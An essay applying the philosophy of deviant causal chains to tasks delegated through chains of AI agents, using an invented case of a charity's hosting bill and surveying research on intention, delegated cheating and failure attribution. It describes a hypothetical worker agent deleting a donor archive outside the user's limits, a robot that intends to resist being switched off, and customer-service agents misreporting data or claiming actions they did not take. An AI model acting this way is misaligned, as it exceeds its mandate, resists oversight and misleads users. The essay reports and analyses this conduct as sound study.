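# Deviant causal chains and outcomes produced through many layers of AI agents

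## What a deviant causal chain is, and how one can arise among AI agents

A deviant causal chain is a sequence of events in which a person's intention causes the result they intended, but by a route that keeps the result from being something they did on purpose. Philosophers who study intentional action have argued about such chains since the 1960s. The same kind of chain can now arise in office work done by AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps, use software tools, and may pass parts of the task to other agents. The person who made the request can then get exactly the result they asked for by a route they never had in mind.

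Two cases dominate the literature, and both come from Donald Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973). In the first, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens without his choosing to let go. In the second, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses widely. The noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death.

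Each man's desire for an outcome causes that outcome. Yet it seems wrong to say that the climber dropped his companion intentionally, and nearly as wrong to say that the gunman killed his victim intentionally.

### The causal theory of action

The two cases cause trouble for the causal theory of action, which holds that behaviour is an intentional action when a fitting mental state, such as an intention, causes it. The main argument for the theory is that it distinguishes the reason someone acted on from other reasons they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either wish would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. Davidson held that the haircut was his real reason because the wish for it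 caused him to go, while the wish for cream soda did not. Anyone who rejects the causal theory has to explain that difference some other way, a demand that philosophers call "Davidson's Challenge".

In its simplest form, the theory is that a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states of the person cause it. Davidson first identified these states as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Later versions usually add an intention between these states and the movement, since a person can go months wanting clean teeth, and knowing that dentists clean them, without intending to see one.

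Counterexamples to a formula like this are easy to construct by keeping the mental states and the movement but having the states cause the movement through something odd. In the climber's case, the odd link is his nervousness. Geert Keil (2007) points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that replacing desires with intentions does not help, because one can retell the story so that the climber has already formed the intention to let go at once when he loses control of his hands.

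So the causal theorist adds that the mental state must cause the behaviour "in the right way". The theory then no longer counts the climber's slip or the death under the pigs as something done intentionally. But someone now has to explain which ways are right, and saying only that they are the ways that aren't deviant explains nothing.

### Where the chain goes wrong

Sorting the cases requires the notion of a basic action, which a person performs directly rather than by performing another action. Moving a finger is the usual example. People perform most other actions by performing basic ones. For example, the gunman means to kill by shooting, to shoot by pulling the trigger, and to pull the trigger by moving his finger.

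Deviance is basic when it occurs between the intention and the person's own bodily movement, as with the climber, and consequential when it occurs between the movement and its intended result, as with the gunman. (Other writers use the terms internal and external, primary and secondary, or antecedential and consequential, though these distinctions don't match exactly.) Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, illustrates both kinds with a woman, Robyn, who wants a cat off the windowsill and intends to wave her hand in its face. If the prospect of being scratched makes her hand shake, and the shaking scares the cat away, the deviance is basic. If she waves as planned, but the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan before the cat notices her hand, and the crash scares the cat away, the deviance is consequential. Mele (1987), in *Intentional Action and Wayward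 Causal Chains*, added tertiary deviance, which occurs before the person forms the intention he finally carries out. For example, a student who favours answer *a* circles *b* by a slip of the pencil, then later copies *b* on to his answer sheet, and *b* is correct.

Deviance can be consequential rather than basic even when it occurs inside the agent's body. Keil borrows an example from Ralf Stoecker in which a man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a drug that does nothing. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The deviance is consequential, as in the pigs example, because everything odd happens after he has done what he set out to do with his hands.

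The two kinds of case differ in whether the person acted at all. The climber's grip failed without his doing anything, whereas the gunman took aim and pulled the trigger on purpose. Davidson holds that one act has many descriptions and is intentional only under some of them. A man who flips a switch may thereby turn on the light and alert a burglar. He does all three with one movement of the hand, but he alerts the burglar unintentionally. In the same way, "pulling the trigger" and "startling the pigs" both describe what the gunman did, but his act was intentional only under the first description.

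### Four questions about one result

People arguing about such cases tend to conflate four questions that can have different answers: whether the person intended the result, whether they caused it, whether they brought it about intentionally, and whether they are responsible for it.

The gunman intended the man's death, and he caused it, since his shot set off the fatal stampede. Most philosophers nevertheless deny that he killed the man intentionally. The case is puzzling because it seems that intending a result and causing it are not enough to make bringing it about intentional. The gunman is still to blame for trying to murder the man, who died. How much he is to blame for the death itself is a separate question.

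The opposite and more familiar case is causing something without intending it. In *Freedom to Act*, Davidson imagines paying at a Paris newsstand with a coin that turns out to be a drachma instead of a franc, and getting a burst of slang for it. He put the coin down intentionally, and he provoked the slang in the sense that his act caused it, but he did not mean to provoke it. Davidson counts everything that a person's intentional acts bring about, whether by plan or by luck, among that person's actions, and he admits that this is generous. Counting this way establishes who did something, but whether they did it intentionally needs a separate argument.

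People can be responsible for damage they didn't cause intentionally, such as damage caused by carelessness. And a person who hands over the keys with a knife at their throat does so intentionally but may not be to blame. So finding that a causal chain is deviant settles whether the person brought about the outcome intentionally, but it is only one consideration in deciding whether they are responsible for it.

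### Whether anyone can spell out "the right way"

In an early attempt, David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must match, at least roughly, the pattern of the person's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun and that the bullet would hit and kill the victim. The events with the pigs did not match that reasoning. Davidson was unsure whether such a proposal could deal with what he called "quaint external causal chains", but he was sure that it could not deal with the climber. To rule out that case, Armstrong would have to add that the reasoning must itself produce the action in the right way, which would still leave "in the right way" unexplained. Davidson wrote that he despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

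Davidson despaired for a theoretical reason. A list of conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant chain would amount to an exceptionless law that whenever these conditions hold, an intentional action of this type occurs. Davidson held that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, because people's beliefs and desires depend on one another in ways that no finite list of conditions captures, and because too many things can interfere along the way.

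Keil calls this position "defeatism" and defends it, largely by examining the repairs that other philosophers have offered. One repair, which he takes from Jerome Shaffer, requires the person to bring about the means intentionally as well as the end. But hardly anything happens exactly as planned, and most mismatches are harmless. Plans also leave out too much detail to settle the matter. The gunman had not thought about pigs, so nothing in his plan excluded them. Alvin Goldman would leave the details of the right kind of causation to neurophysiology. But a physiologist can look for what marks a case as deviant only after someone has sorted the deviant cases from the normal ones by other means, and nothing in the gunman's brain or nerves misfired. Myles Brand requires that nothing come between intention and movement. That addresses the climber's case but not what happens after a shot. John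 Searle requires the intention to stay effective throughout. Keil replies that the bullet is too fast for the gunman to do anything about it.

Keil traces these failures to a single source, which is that the world is more detailed than anyone's picture of it. An intention, like a novel, leaves many things open. If Flaubert does not tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no answer. Real events settle every detail, sometimes in ways the person never considered, as in the case of the pigs. On Keil's account, the person can therefore say what a deviant chain deviates from only afterwards, when they know what happened and can say "I didn't mean to do it like that". Keil denies that this lets people disown any result that turns out badly, because their state of mind beforehand already fixed what they would have said if someone with foreknowledge had described the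 complication and asked. This answer is reasonable, but it replaces a question about causes with one about how somebody would have answered a question nobody asked, which can be just as hard to establish.

Other philosophers have kept looking for an analysis. In 1987 Mele thought the problems of the climber and the pigs were both solved, and he took his student's lucky answer as a reason to do more work rather than give up. In *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, Adams (1989) hoped to handle every kind of deviance with a single requirement, that the person keep control of the behaviour through feedback. He applied it to the student and to a man whose nerves make him drop a vase, but it covers only the person's own part in the action. The gunman's part is over once he has pulled the trigger, and for cases like his Adams referred readers to other work. In *Bending it Like Beckham*, Schlosser defends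 a solution on which mental states cause what they do because of their contents. According to Blake-Turner, causal theories remain popular, and some of their defenders have begun to appeal to dispositions instead.

Another reply is that dropping the causal theory would not avoid the problem, because its rivals face it too. Some philosophers explain an action by its goal rather than its causes. Barry argues that they also need an "in the right way" clause. In his example, a hopeless basketball player flings the ball wildly, intending that very throw to go in. The ball veers far off, but an onlooker collapses laughing onto a switch that starts a fan, and the fan blows the ball through the hoop. The player threw the ball in order to sink the shot, yet he did not sink it intentionally. Paul's *Deviant Formal Causation* raises a parallel objection to the view, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe,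 that a special kind of knowledge of what one is doing makes an action intentional.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists half a dozen strategies and reports that none has won agreement, so nobody can settle a new case by applying an accepted definition of deviance. The debate has produced a set of tests, such as whether the events followed the plan or whether a different intention would have led to a different result. Each test identifies something that goes wrong in the clear cases, but each has counterexamples. Passing or failing a test is therefore evidence for a verdict, and when two tests disagree someone has to weigh them. A test deserves more weight if it gets cases like the climber and the pigs right, because philosophers agree almost completely about those cases even though they cannot agree on any analysis.

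### Deviance after the request is sent

The user is the person whose request starts a chain of agents. Their part is usually small, and nothing interferes with it. They decide what they want, type it and send it. They undoubtedly send the request intentionally, and anything that goes astray does so later, so most deviance among AI agents is consequential. Basic deviance by the user must be rare. It would occur if, like the climber, a user were so appalled by what they were about to ask for that their trembling finger hit the key.

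This makes a disagreement between Davidson and Keil matter in practice. Davidson, like many others in the debate, found basic deviance the harder problem, while Keil thinks the other kind is harder. The climber lost control of his own hands, so we can at least point to a failure in him. The gunman deliberated, aimed and fired without any such failure, and nothing about him marks the chain as deviant. If Keil is right, chains of AI agents belong to the harder kind.

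They also differ from the gunman's shot in two respects. He had a fairly definite picture of how his victim would die, while a user who delegates a task often has no picture of how it will be done, and delegates partly to avoid needing one. The links after his shot were the actions of pigs, but some of the links after a request may be other agents' choices, and that could change the verdict.

### The treasurer's hosting bill

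An invented case illustrates these difficulties. A charity pays a company $3,000 a month to host its website. The treasurer asks an AI assistant to bring the bill under $2,000 and keep the donation page running. The assistant passes the request to a planning agent, which breaks it into steps and gives them to a worker agent. The worker carries them out using software tools. Any agent, tool or person between the treasurer's request and the result is an intermediary. Each point where an intermediary passes on the task and its limits is a hand-off.

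The bill falls to $1,900 and the donation page stays up. What varies is the route, the sequence of events by which the bill in fact came down:

- (a) The worker closes servers that were standing idle.
- (b) The worker sends the hosting company a malformed request. The request causes a fault, and the company credits the charity $1,100.
- (c) The worker deletes the charity's donor archive to save on storage.
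- (d) The hosting company's own sales agent, which is also an AI agent, decides to grant the discount needed to meet the target.

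## Settling what the user intended and which means were left open

All four routes bring the bill down to $1,900. Nobody can tell from the events alone whether any of them is deviant, because a route can deviate only from a plan. So whoever judges the case has to start by writing down the treasurer's plan as it stood when she sent the request.

The end of her plan is a bill under $2,000, and its one stated limit is that the donation page keeps running. The plan includes almost no means, only that she will ask the assistant and the assistant will manage it somehow. The rest is latitude, the range of means her plan leaves to the intermediaries. Latitude is the hardest part to write down because she never put it into words.

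### Plans with blanks in them

Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains how something incomplete can still be a plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, an intention about the future settles a question, so the person can stop deliberating and coordinate other decisions around it. Someone who decides to spend a vacation in Daytona Beach rather than Poughkeepsie has settled where to go, but still has to decide how long to stay and which hotel to book as the trip gets closer.

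The vacationer personally chooses the steps that the original plan left open, but the treasurer leaves that to the worker, so the step "close the idle servers" will appear only in the worker's plan. If the treasurer's plan included only the steps she had thought of, even version (a), where the worker closes those servers, would be deviant, and nobody could do anything intentionally through an assistant. The judge therefore has to read her plan as permitting any means within a certain range. A step inside that range belongs to the plan even though she never considered it.

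The treasurer's other plans help determine which means she left open. Bratman counts standing policies as plans too, and he holds that a person's plans have to cohere. Suppose she plans to write to last year's donors in December, and the charity has a policy of keeping its donation records. Deleting the donor archive would defeat both, so that option was closed even if she didn't think about the archive when she typed her request.

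### How closely the route has to match

Like Armstrong, Myles Brand, Alfred Mele and other philosophers answer consequential deviance by comparing the route to the result with what the person had in mind. On this view, a person brings about a result intentionally only if it comes about more or less as they planned, so the death under the pigs does not count as intentional. Paul states the general idea as two conditions. The person's intention must cause what happens, and what happens must sufficiently match the person's picture of the aim, perhaps including a plan for reaching it.

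The difficulty is in the word "sufficiently", because whether the outcome matches the plan depends on how much detail the description of the plan includes. If the gunman's plan was simply to fire so that the man would die as a result, the death under the pigs matches it. But even a fatal shot an inch to the left fails to match if the plan included the exact spot where the bullet would strike. For delegated work, it is reasonable to describe the plan at the level of detail at which the person had grounds to expect success. The gunman expected his shot to work because bullets kill, not because of the gun's noise. The treasurer expected her request to work because charities often pay for hosting they could do without, and an assistant can find and cut it.

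At that level of detail, version (a) matches her plan, but version (b) does not, since she had no reason to expect savings from a fault. Version (c) is harder to judge. The worker deletes the donor archive, so the charity stores less and pays less, which is an ordinary way to lower a hosting bill. If something is wrong with (c), it is the worker's choice of what to delete.

Matching the plan is also not enough to make an outcome intentional. Paul takes an example from Mele that works like the climber's: a philosopher intends to knock over his glass of water, and the intention upsets him so much that his shaking hand knocks the glass to the floor. The same thing could happen further along a chain of agents. If the treasurer's request crashed the planning agent, and the crash happened to switch off exactly the servers that the worker would have closed, the outcome would fit the plan step by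 step but still be a fluke.

John Searle tries to exclude such cases by building the causal condition into the intention. On his account, the philosopher intends to knock over the glass by way of carrying out this very intention. A nervous tremor does not carry out an intention, so what happened was not what he intended. This does seem to describe what people want when they set out to do something. But the judge still has to determine whether the bill fell "by way of carrying out" the treasurer's intention, and that phrase is hardly clearer than "in the right way".

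### Whether "by any means" rules out deviance

Suppose the treasurer had written "I don't care how you do it". If her plan allowed any route, no route could deviate from it, and all four versions would count as going to plan.

Keil considers a woman who wants to die and combines four methods to be certain. They interfere with one another, she survives them all, and she dies of pneumonia three days later. If her intention was to die no matter how, she seems to have carried it out. Keil calls such intentions "stoic" and argues that there are probably none. The woman could not have foreseen what happened, so her intention could not have included it. She might have said "so be it" had she known, but an attitude formed afterwards cannot have been part of the cause. If people could intend a result under every conceivable accident, little would remain of the difference between what they do and what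 happens to them.

That argument counts against unlimited latitude but not against wide latitude. People often have no preference among many possible routes, and delegating would be useless if they had to have one. "I don't care how" is most naturally read as a remark about means, and a means is something that somebody uses. In version (b) nobody used the fault to save money, so even the careless wording does not make the fault part of the plan. In version (c), however, the worker did use the deletion to save money, so the wording alone would seem to permit it.

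A plan has limits that its owner did not state. A homeowner who tells a plumber to stop a leak whatever it takes has not agreed to have the kitchen demolished, because the homeowner's other plans, such as cooking dinner there, already rule that out. In the same way, the treasurer's plans for her December letter rule out deleting the archive.

This reply is open to abuse, since a user could claim to have had an unstated limit whenever a result turned out badly. Keil's safeguard was to ask what the person would have said beforehand if someone had described the complication. Nobody can observe that answer, so it helps to look for evidence from before the result, such as the charity's record-keeping policy or a draft of the letter to donors. If the treasurer complained after version (a) that she would rather have moved to a cheaper data centre, nothing earlier would support her, and the judge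 could treat the complaint as a preference she formed after seeing the outcome. Limits that she did state raise a separate problem, since an intermediary may fail to pass them on, but they remain part of her plan.

### A formal definition of what someone intended

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention that removes some of the guesswork from judging what someone intended. They wrote it for AI systems, though most of their examples concern people. As a first approximation, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

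In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the insurance money anyway, leaving the garage alone would suit him just as well, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew he would.

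Ward and colleagues then refine the definition in two ways. First, it considers sets of outcomes, because an agent may act for several reasons together. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and claim a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she could have only one of these. Guaranteeing any one of them would therefore not make keeping the money just as good as giving it. The definition uses a set from which nothing can be dropped, which excludes side effects such as Alice starting to receive the charity's newsletter. Second, the definition picks out the circumstances in which the agent meant to cause the outcome, and includes no more of them than necessary. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to choose that course at random, the spy did not intentionally cause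 it to go there.

In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent followed, $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative it could have followed, and $U$ the agent's utilities. The agent intended the outcomes $Y$ in circumstances $W$ if, for some alternative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

and no smaller $Y$ or $W$ would do. The left side is what the agent expected from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes $Y$, in circumstances $W$, were fixed at the values they would have had under the actual policy.

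Suppose the worker in version (c) assigns a value of 10 to a bill under $2,000 with the donation page running, and no value to anything else. Deleting the archive yields 10 and doing nothing yields 0. If we fix the bill at $1,900, doing nothing also yields 10, so the worker intended to lower the bill. If we instead fix the deletion, the charity stops paying to store the archive, the bill falls, and doing nothing again yields 10. So the worker also intended to delete the archive, as a means. Ward and colleagues want this result. In their example of a robot that fetches coffee, the robot intends every necessary step, including resisting anyone who tries to switch it off first. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, reports that English law treats means the same way: a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt an official.

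However, the result depends on how the modeller divides up the events. One could separate "the storage is empty" from "the charity has lost its records", and only the first lowers the bill. If we hold the loss of the records fixed while the storage stays full, the bill remains at $3,000 and doing nothing yields 0. On that model, the worker intended only to empty the storage, and the loss of the records was a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. The definition gives no rule for choosing between the two models. If the archive was the only copy, the finer division looks artificial, because deleting it and losing the records were the same event.

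The treasurer made a different decision, to send the request. If the bill were certain to fall anyway, sending nothing would have been just as good, so she intended the lower bill. The donation page would have stayed up if she had sent nothing, so keeping it up does not explain why she sent a request, only why she chose this one over a shorter one without the clause about the page. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent intentionally causes only the outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world. The treasurer did not think her request would remove the archive, so she did not intend to destroy it.

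### Louis and his uncle

Ward and colleagues illustrate the role of beliefs with a deviant causal chain. Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues conclude that Louis did not intentionally cause his uncle's death, because he did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle. The case goes back to one that Roderick Chisholm published in 1966, in which a reckless driver runs over a pedestrian without knowing that this is the uncle he wants to kill.

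That verdict is right, but the explanation covers only half of what went wrong. Suppose Louis recognises his uncle at the roadside and becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills him. Louis knows who is in front of the car, but he still does not kill his uncle intentionally, for the same reason that the climber does not drop his companion intentionally.

Ward and colleagues define the intention with which someone acts, which they distinguish from intentional action, but they do not claim to have solved this problem. The distinction matters in the gunman's case. He fired with the intention of causing the death, because he would have had no reason to shoot if his victim were certain to die anyway. That is true whether the bullet or the pigs killed the man. The definition can therefore help to write down the plan, but someone still has to compare the plan with how the outcome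 came about.

The definition also covers only a single decision by a single agent, while the treasurer's request led to decisions by an assistant, a planning agent and a worker. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for causal reasoning about several agents who respond to one another, and argues that this framework subsumes the causal models earlier work used to define blame and intent. A modeller could use it to represent the whole chain. But showing that the worker deleted the archive for a reason does not show that the treasurer had the same reason.

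The AI agents in the chain pose a further problem, because nobody can easily examine their model of the world. Ward and colleagues suggest changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They told GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, that a user thought he was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. It advised him to call for help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which they took as evidence that it had intended to get him to seek help. One could rerun the worker's task in the same way with the bill already at $1,900.

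The method can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that the new sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about, or shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The refusal therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, as a naive reading would conclude.

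### The user who leaves the means vague on purpose

So far the treasurer has been innocent, but she might have suspected that only the archive was big enough to save $1,000 a month, and kept her request vague to avoid asking for its deletion. In that case the deletion was part of her plan. The judge has to compare the route with the plan she had, which may be more specific than the one she wrote down.

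Experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) suggest that people do use vagueness in this way. In the first experiment, 597 participants saw ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three randomly assigned ways. Some wrote a rule for each number on the die. Some trained the program on one of three sets of example reports, which ranged from honest to wholly dishonest. The rest set a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

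| How participants reported or delegated | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose example reports | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 participants let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar. Because participants were randomly assigned to use the dial or write rules, the difference cannot come from one group being more honest to begin with. Many people who would not have written "when the die shows 2, report 6" were apparently willing to turn a dial that had the same effect.

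It is less clear what each of them intended. Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of "maximize accuracy" as at least partial cheating, but someone who chose a middle position may have thought of it as a compromise rather than a request for lies. They explain the pattern by arguing that dishonesty is morally easier when people don't have to spell it out, but their questions about participants' moral emotions gave no clear result. The only way to earn more than the dice allowed was to misreport them, so a participant who understood this and chose "maximize profit" had in effect chosen misreporting. By contrast, there are many honest ways to save on hosting, so the treasurer's wish to save is poor evidence that she wanted any particular one of them.

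Köbis and colleagues also tested ordinary written instructions, which are closer to her case. Each of 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent. The participants classified 25% of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, about the level for explicit rules and far below that for the dial. Independent readers put it at 40%, mainly because they saw requests for partial cheating that the participants had not declared. The participants may have been hiding something, or the readers may have been too suspicious. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Few readers would think the first half was sincere, but it would be hard to prove from the message alone that its writer intended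 any particular lie.

### The verdict on version (c)

The innocent treasurer never considered the archive. She intended to lower the bill, and it fell in the way she had grounds to expect, because the charity stopped paying for something it had been storing. So as far as the plan goes, she lowered it intentionally.

Breaking a limit does not make the result an accident, though someone could object that the saving was not according to plan because the treasurer's plan excluded deleting the archive. If a customer tells a courier to deliver a parcel by noon without parking on the pavement, and he parks on the pavement and delivers it at eleven, the customer has still had the parcel delivered on purpose. Similarly, the treasurer can rightly say that she didn't mean the archive to be deleted, but she can't sensibly say that she didn't mean the bill to go down.

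The treasurer did not destroy the archive intentionally. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman calls the claim that people do something intentionally only if they intend to do it the "Simple View", and he lists Searle among those who accept something close to it. On that view, the destruction was not intentional because she did not intend it. Bratman rejects the Simple View, but those who reject it need something else to make the destruction intentional, most likely that she knew it would happen. Ashton describes a legal category of this kind, oblique intent, for side effects that a person foresees as virtually certain, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance. The treasurer did not foresee that the archive would be destroyed. If she had known that no other cut could bring the bill under $2,000, the verdict on the archive would change, but not the verdict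 on the bill.

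## Reconstructing the route and finding where it left the plan

Once the treasurer's plan is written down, the judge needs a record of events to compare it with. For each hand-off, the judge has to find out what the sender asked for, which limits the request included, and what the recipient did. The judge then reads forwards from the treasurer's message and looks for the first step outside her plan.

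That step can occur in four places. At a hand-off, the assistant might tell the planning agent to get the bill under $2,000 but leave out the clause about the donation page. Everyone further along could then follow instructions perfectly and still take the page down. Inside an intermediary, the worker might receive the whole instruction but misread or disregard part of it. In a tool, a bug might close the wrong server even though the worker named the right one. After the last tool call, something might go wrong in the outside world, as when a clerk at the hosting company applies another customer's discount to the charity's account.

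The point where the route left the plan shows who chose the departure, if anyone did. In version (c), the decision to delete the donor archive was the planning agent's if it wrote "delete the donor archive", and the worker's if the planning agent wrote only "cut storage costs". The treasurer's plan is the same either way, but who made the decision matters when asking whether another agent's choice displaces hers.

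Some departures make no difference, because the route can leave the plan and come back to it. If a server rejects a badly written command and the worker sends a correct one a second later, nobody would call the result a fluke. The judge therefore needs to find the first departure that led to the result.

### Why the final bill is not enough

Suppose that in version (b) the worker's malformed request was meant to close the idle servers. An auditor who checks only the end state finds a $1,900 bill and a working donation page, as in version (a). The invoice helps a little because it shows a $1,100 credit instead of a shorter list of servers, but an invoice for version (d), where the sales agent grants a discount, could look much the same.

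The full record is enough to tell them apart. In version (b), the instructions are correct all the way down to the worker, and the first departure from the plan is the request the worker writes. (If the worker wrote the request correctly and its software garbled it, the first departure is in the tool.) The fault and the credit come later, in the outside world. The credit is the strangest event on the route, and someone who saw only the invoice would look for the problem in the hosting company's billing department, several steps after the first departure.

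### Tracing failures in groups of agents

Reading such records is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark which much of the later work builds on. They collected logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents that had failed to answer questions requiring web searches and similar work. People designed one system, Magentic-One, by hand, and an algorithm assembled the others. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and the step responsible for each of 184 failures. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers, and the three settled those by discussion.

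Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive when

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

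The definition is hard to apply because nobody has seen the corrected run. It keeps everything before the correction and adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any log decisive, however trivial, because a run with no further mistakes will succeed if the task is possible. In practice the experts looked for the most serious mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues admit that seriousness can be subjective. One could instead correct the step and run the system again, as the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for. But a single rerun proves little, since the same agents may act differently the second time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that a failure must have one responsible step. That seems right for many hand-offs. If the assistant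 leaves out a limit and the worker fails to ask an obvious question, either could have prevented the damage.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, look for the decisive mistakes. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average. It identified the exact step more often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, but still in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have found the step in 19% of the algorithm-built systems' logs and 4% of Magentic-One's. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a guess can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, which is partly why naming the agent is easier.

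Newer methods do better, though it isn't clear which is best. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *ReCast* (2026) both report the best results on Who&When for finding the step. *ReCast* also reports that its first guess was right for 35.7% of the logs from one type of system in TraceElephant, 27.0% of those from another, and 84.1% of the logs in AFTraj-2K. The runner-up was within five percentage points on all three sets of logs, so accuracy seems to depend more on the logs than on which leading method is used.

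For the first type of system on TraceElephant, the right step was among *ReCast*'s top five candidates 78% of the time. This shortlist would save a human investigator a lot of reading, but the investigator shouldn't rely on the first candidate alone to decide where a route left the plan.

These methods also start from a failure. Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs that failed, so version (b) would never have entered their collection. Nothing in it would count as an error under their definition either, because correcting the worker's request would have changed the route but not the outcome. The idle servers would have closed and the bill would still have come to $1,900.

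### Successes reached by a wrong procedure

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examines successful runs and calls one a corrupt success if the agent reaches the correct end state but violates a required procedure. The study tested three models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a retailer. A success counted as clean only if the agent followed the company's rules, described those rules accurately, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions.

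| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking in the retail tasks when judged by end states alone, but lost to it when only clean successes counted.

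GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that it had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% of its verdicts. They checked only violations that GPT-5 had flagged, so the true rates could be higher if the model missed many others.

These figures are not rates of deviance. An agent that changes a customer's flight correctly but misdescribes the baggage rules has produced a corrupt success, but the customer has still changed the flight intentionally. Version (b), by contrast, could pass all six conditions, since a malformed request need not break any rule and the worker might report it honestly. The method is better suited to version (c), but only if someone gave the worker the charity's record-keeping policy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect violations of unwritten norms, and the treasurer's unspoken plan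 to write to last year's donors is a similar constraint.

A few runs look more like the gunman's case. The program playing the customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't carry out the action, but the benchmark still recorded a success. Cao and colleagues call these "accidental successes" and blame the benchmark's design.

### How much of an effect passes through other agents

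A log shows the order of events but not how much each agent's response contributed to the outcome. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), by Triantafyllou and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how much of the effect of one agent's action on the outcome passes through the responses of whichever other agents the investigator selects.

A variant of version (d) has three agents. The planning agent cancels a backup service that costs $200 a month. The worker notices the cancellation and closes servers costing $300. The hosting company's sales agent sees a customer cutting back and offers a $600 discount. The bill falls from $3,000 to $1,900. In this variant, neither of the other agents would have done anything if the planning agent had kept the backup service, so the total effect of its action is $1,100.

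To find how much of the effect passes through the sales agent, we keep the cancellation and the server closures as they were, but have the sales agent act as it would have without the cancellation. It then offers no discount, and the bill is $2,500 instead of $1,900, so $600 of the effect passes through the sales agent. The same calculation gives $300 for the worker and $900 for the two together. The remaining $200 comes from the cancellation itself, without a response from anyone. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) develops this kind of division, separating the part of an effect that runs through later agents' actions from the part that runs through changes in their environment.

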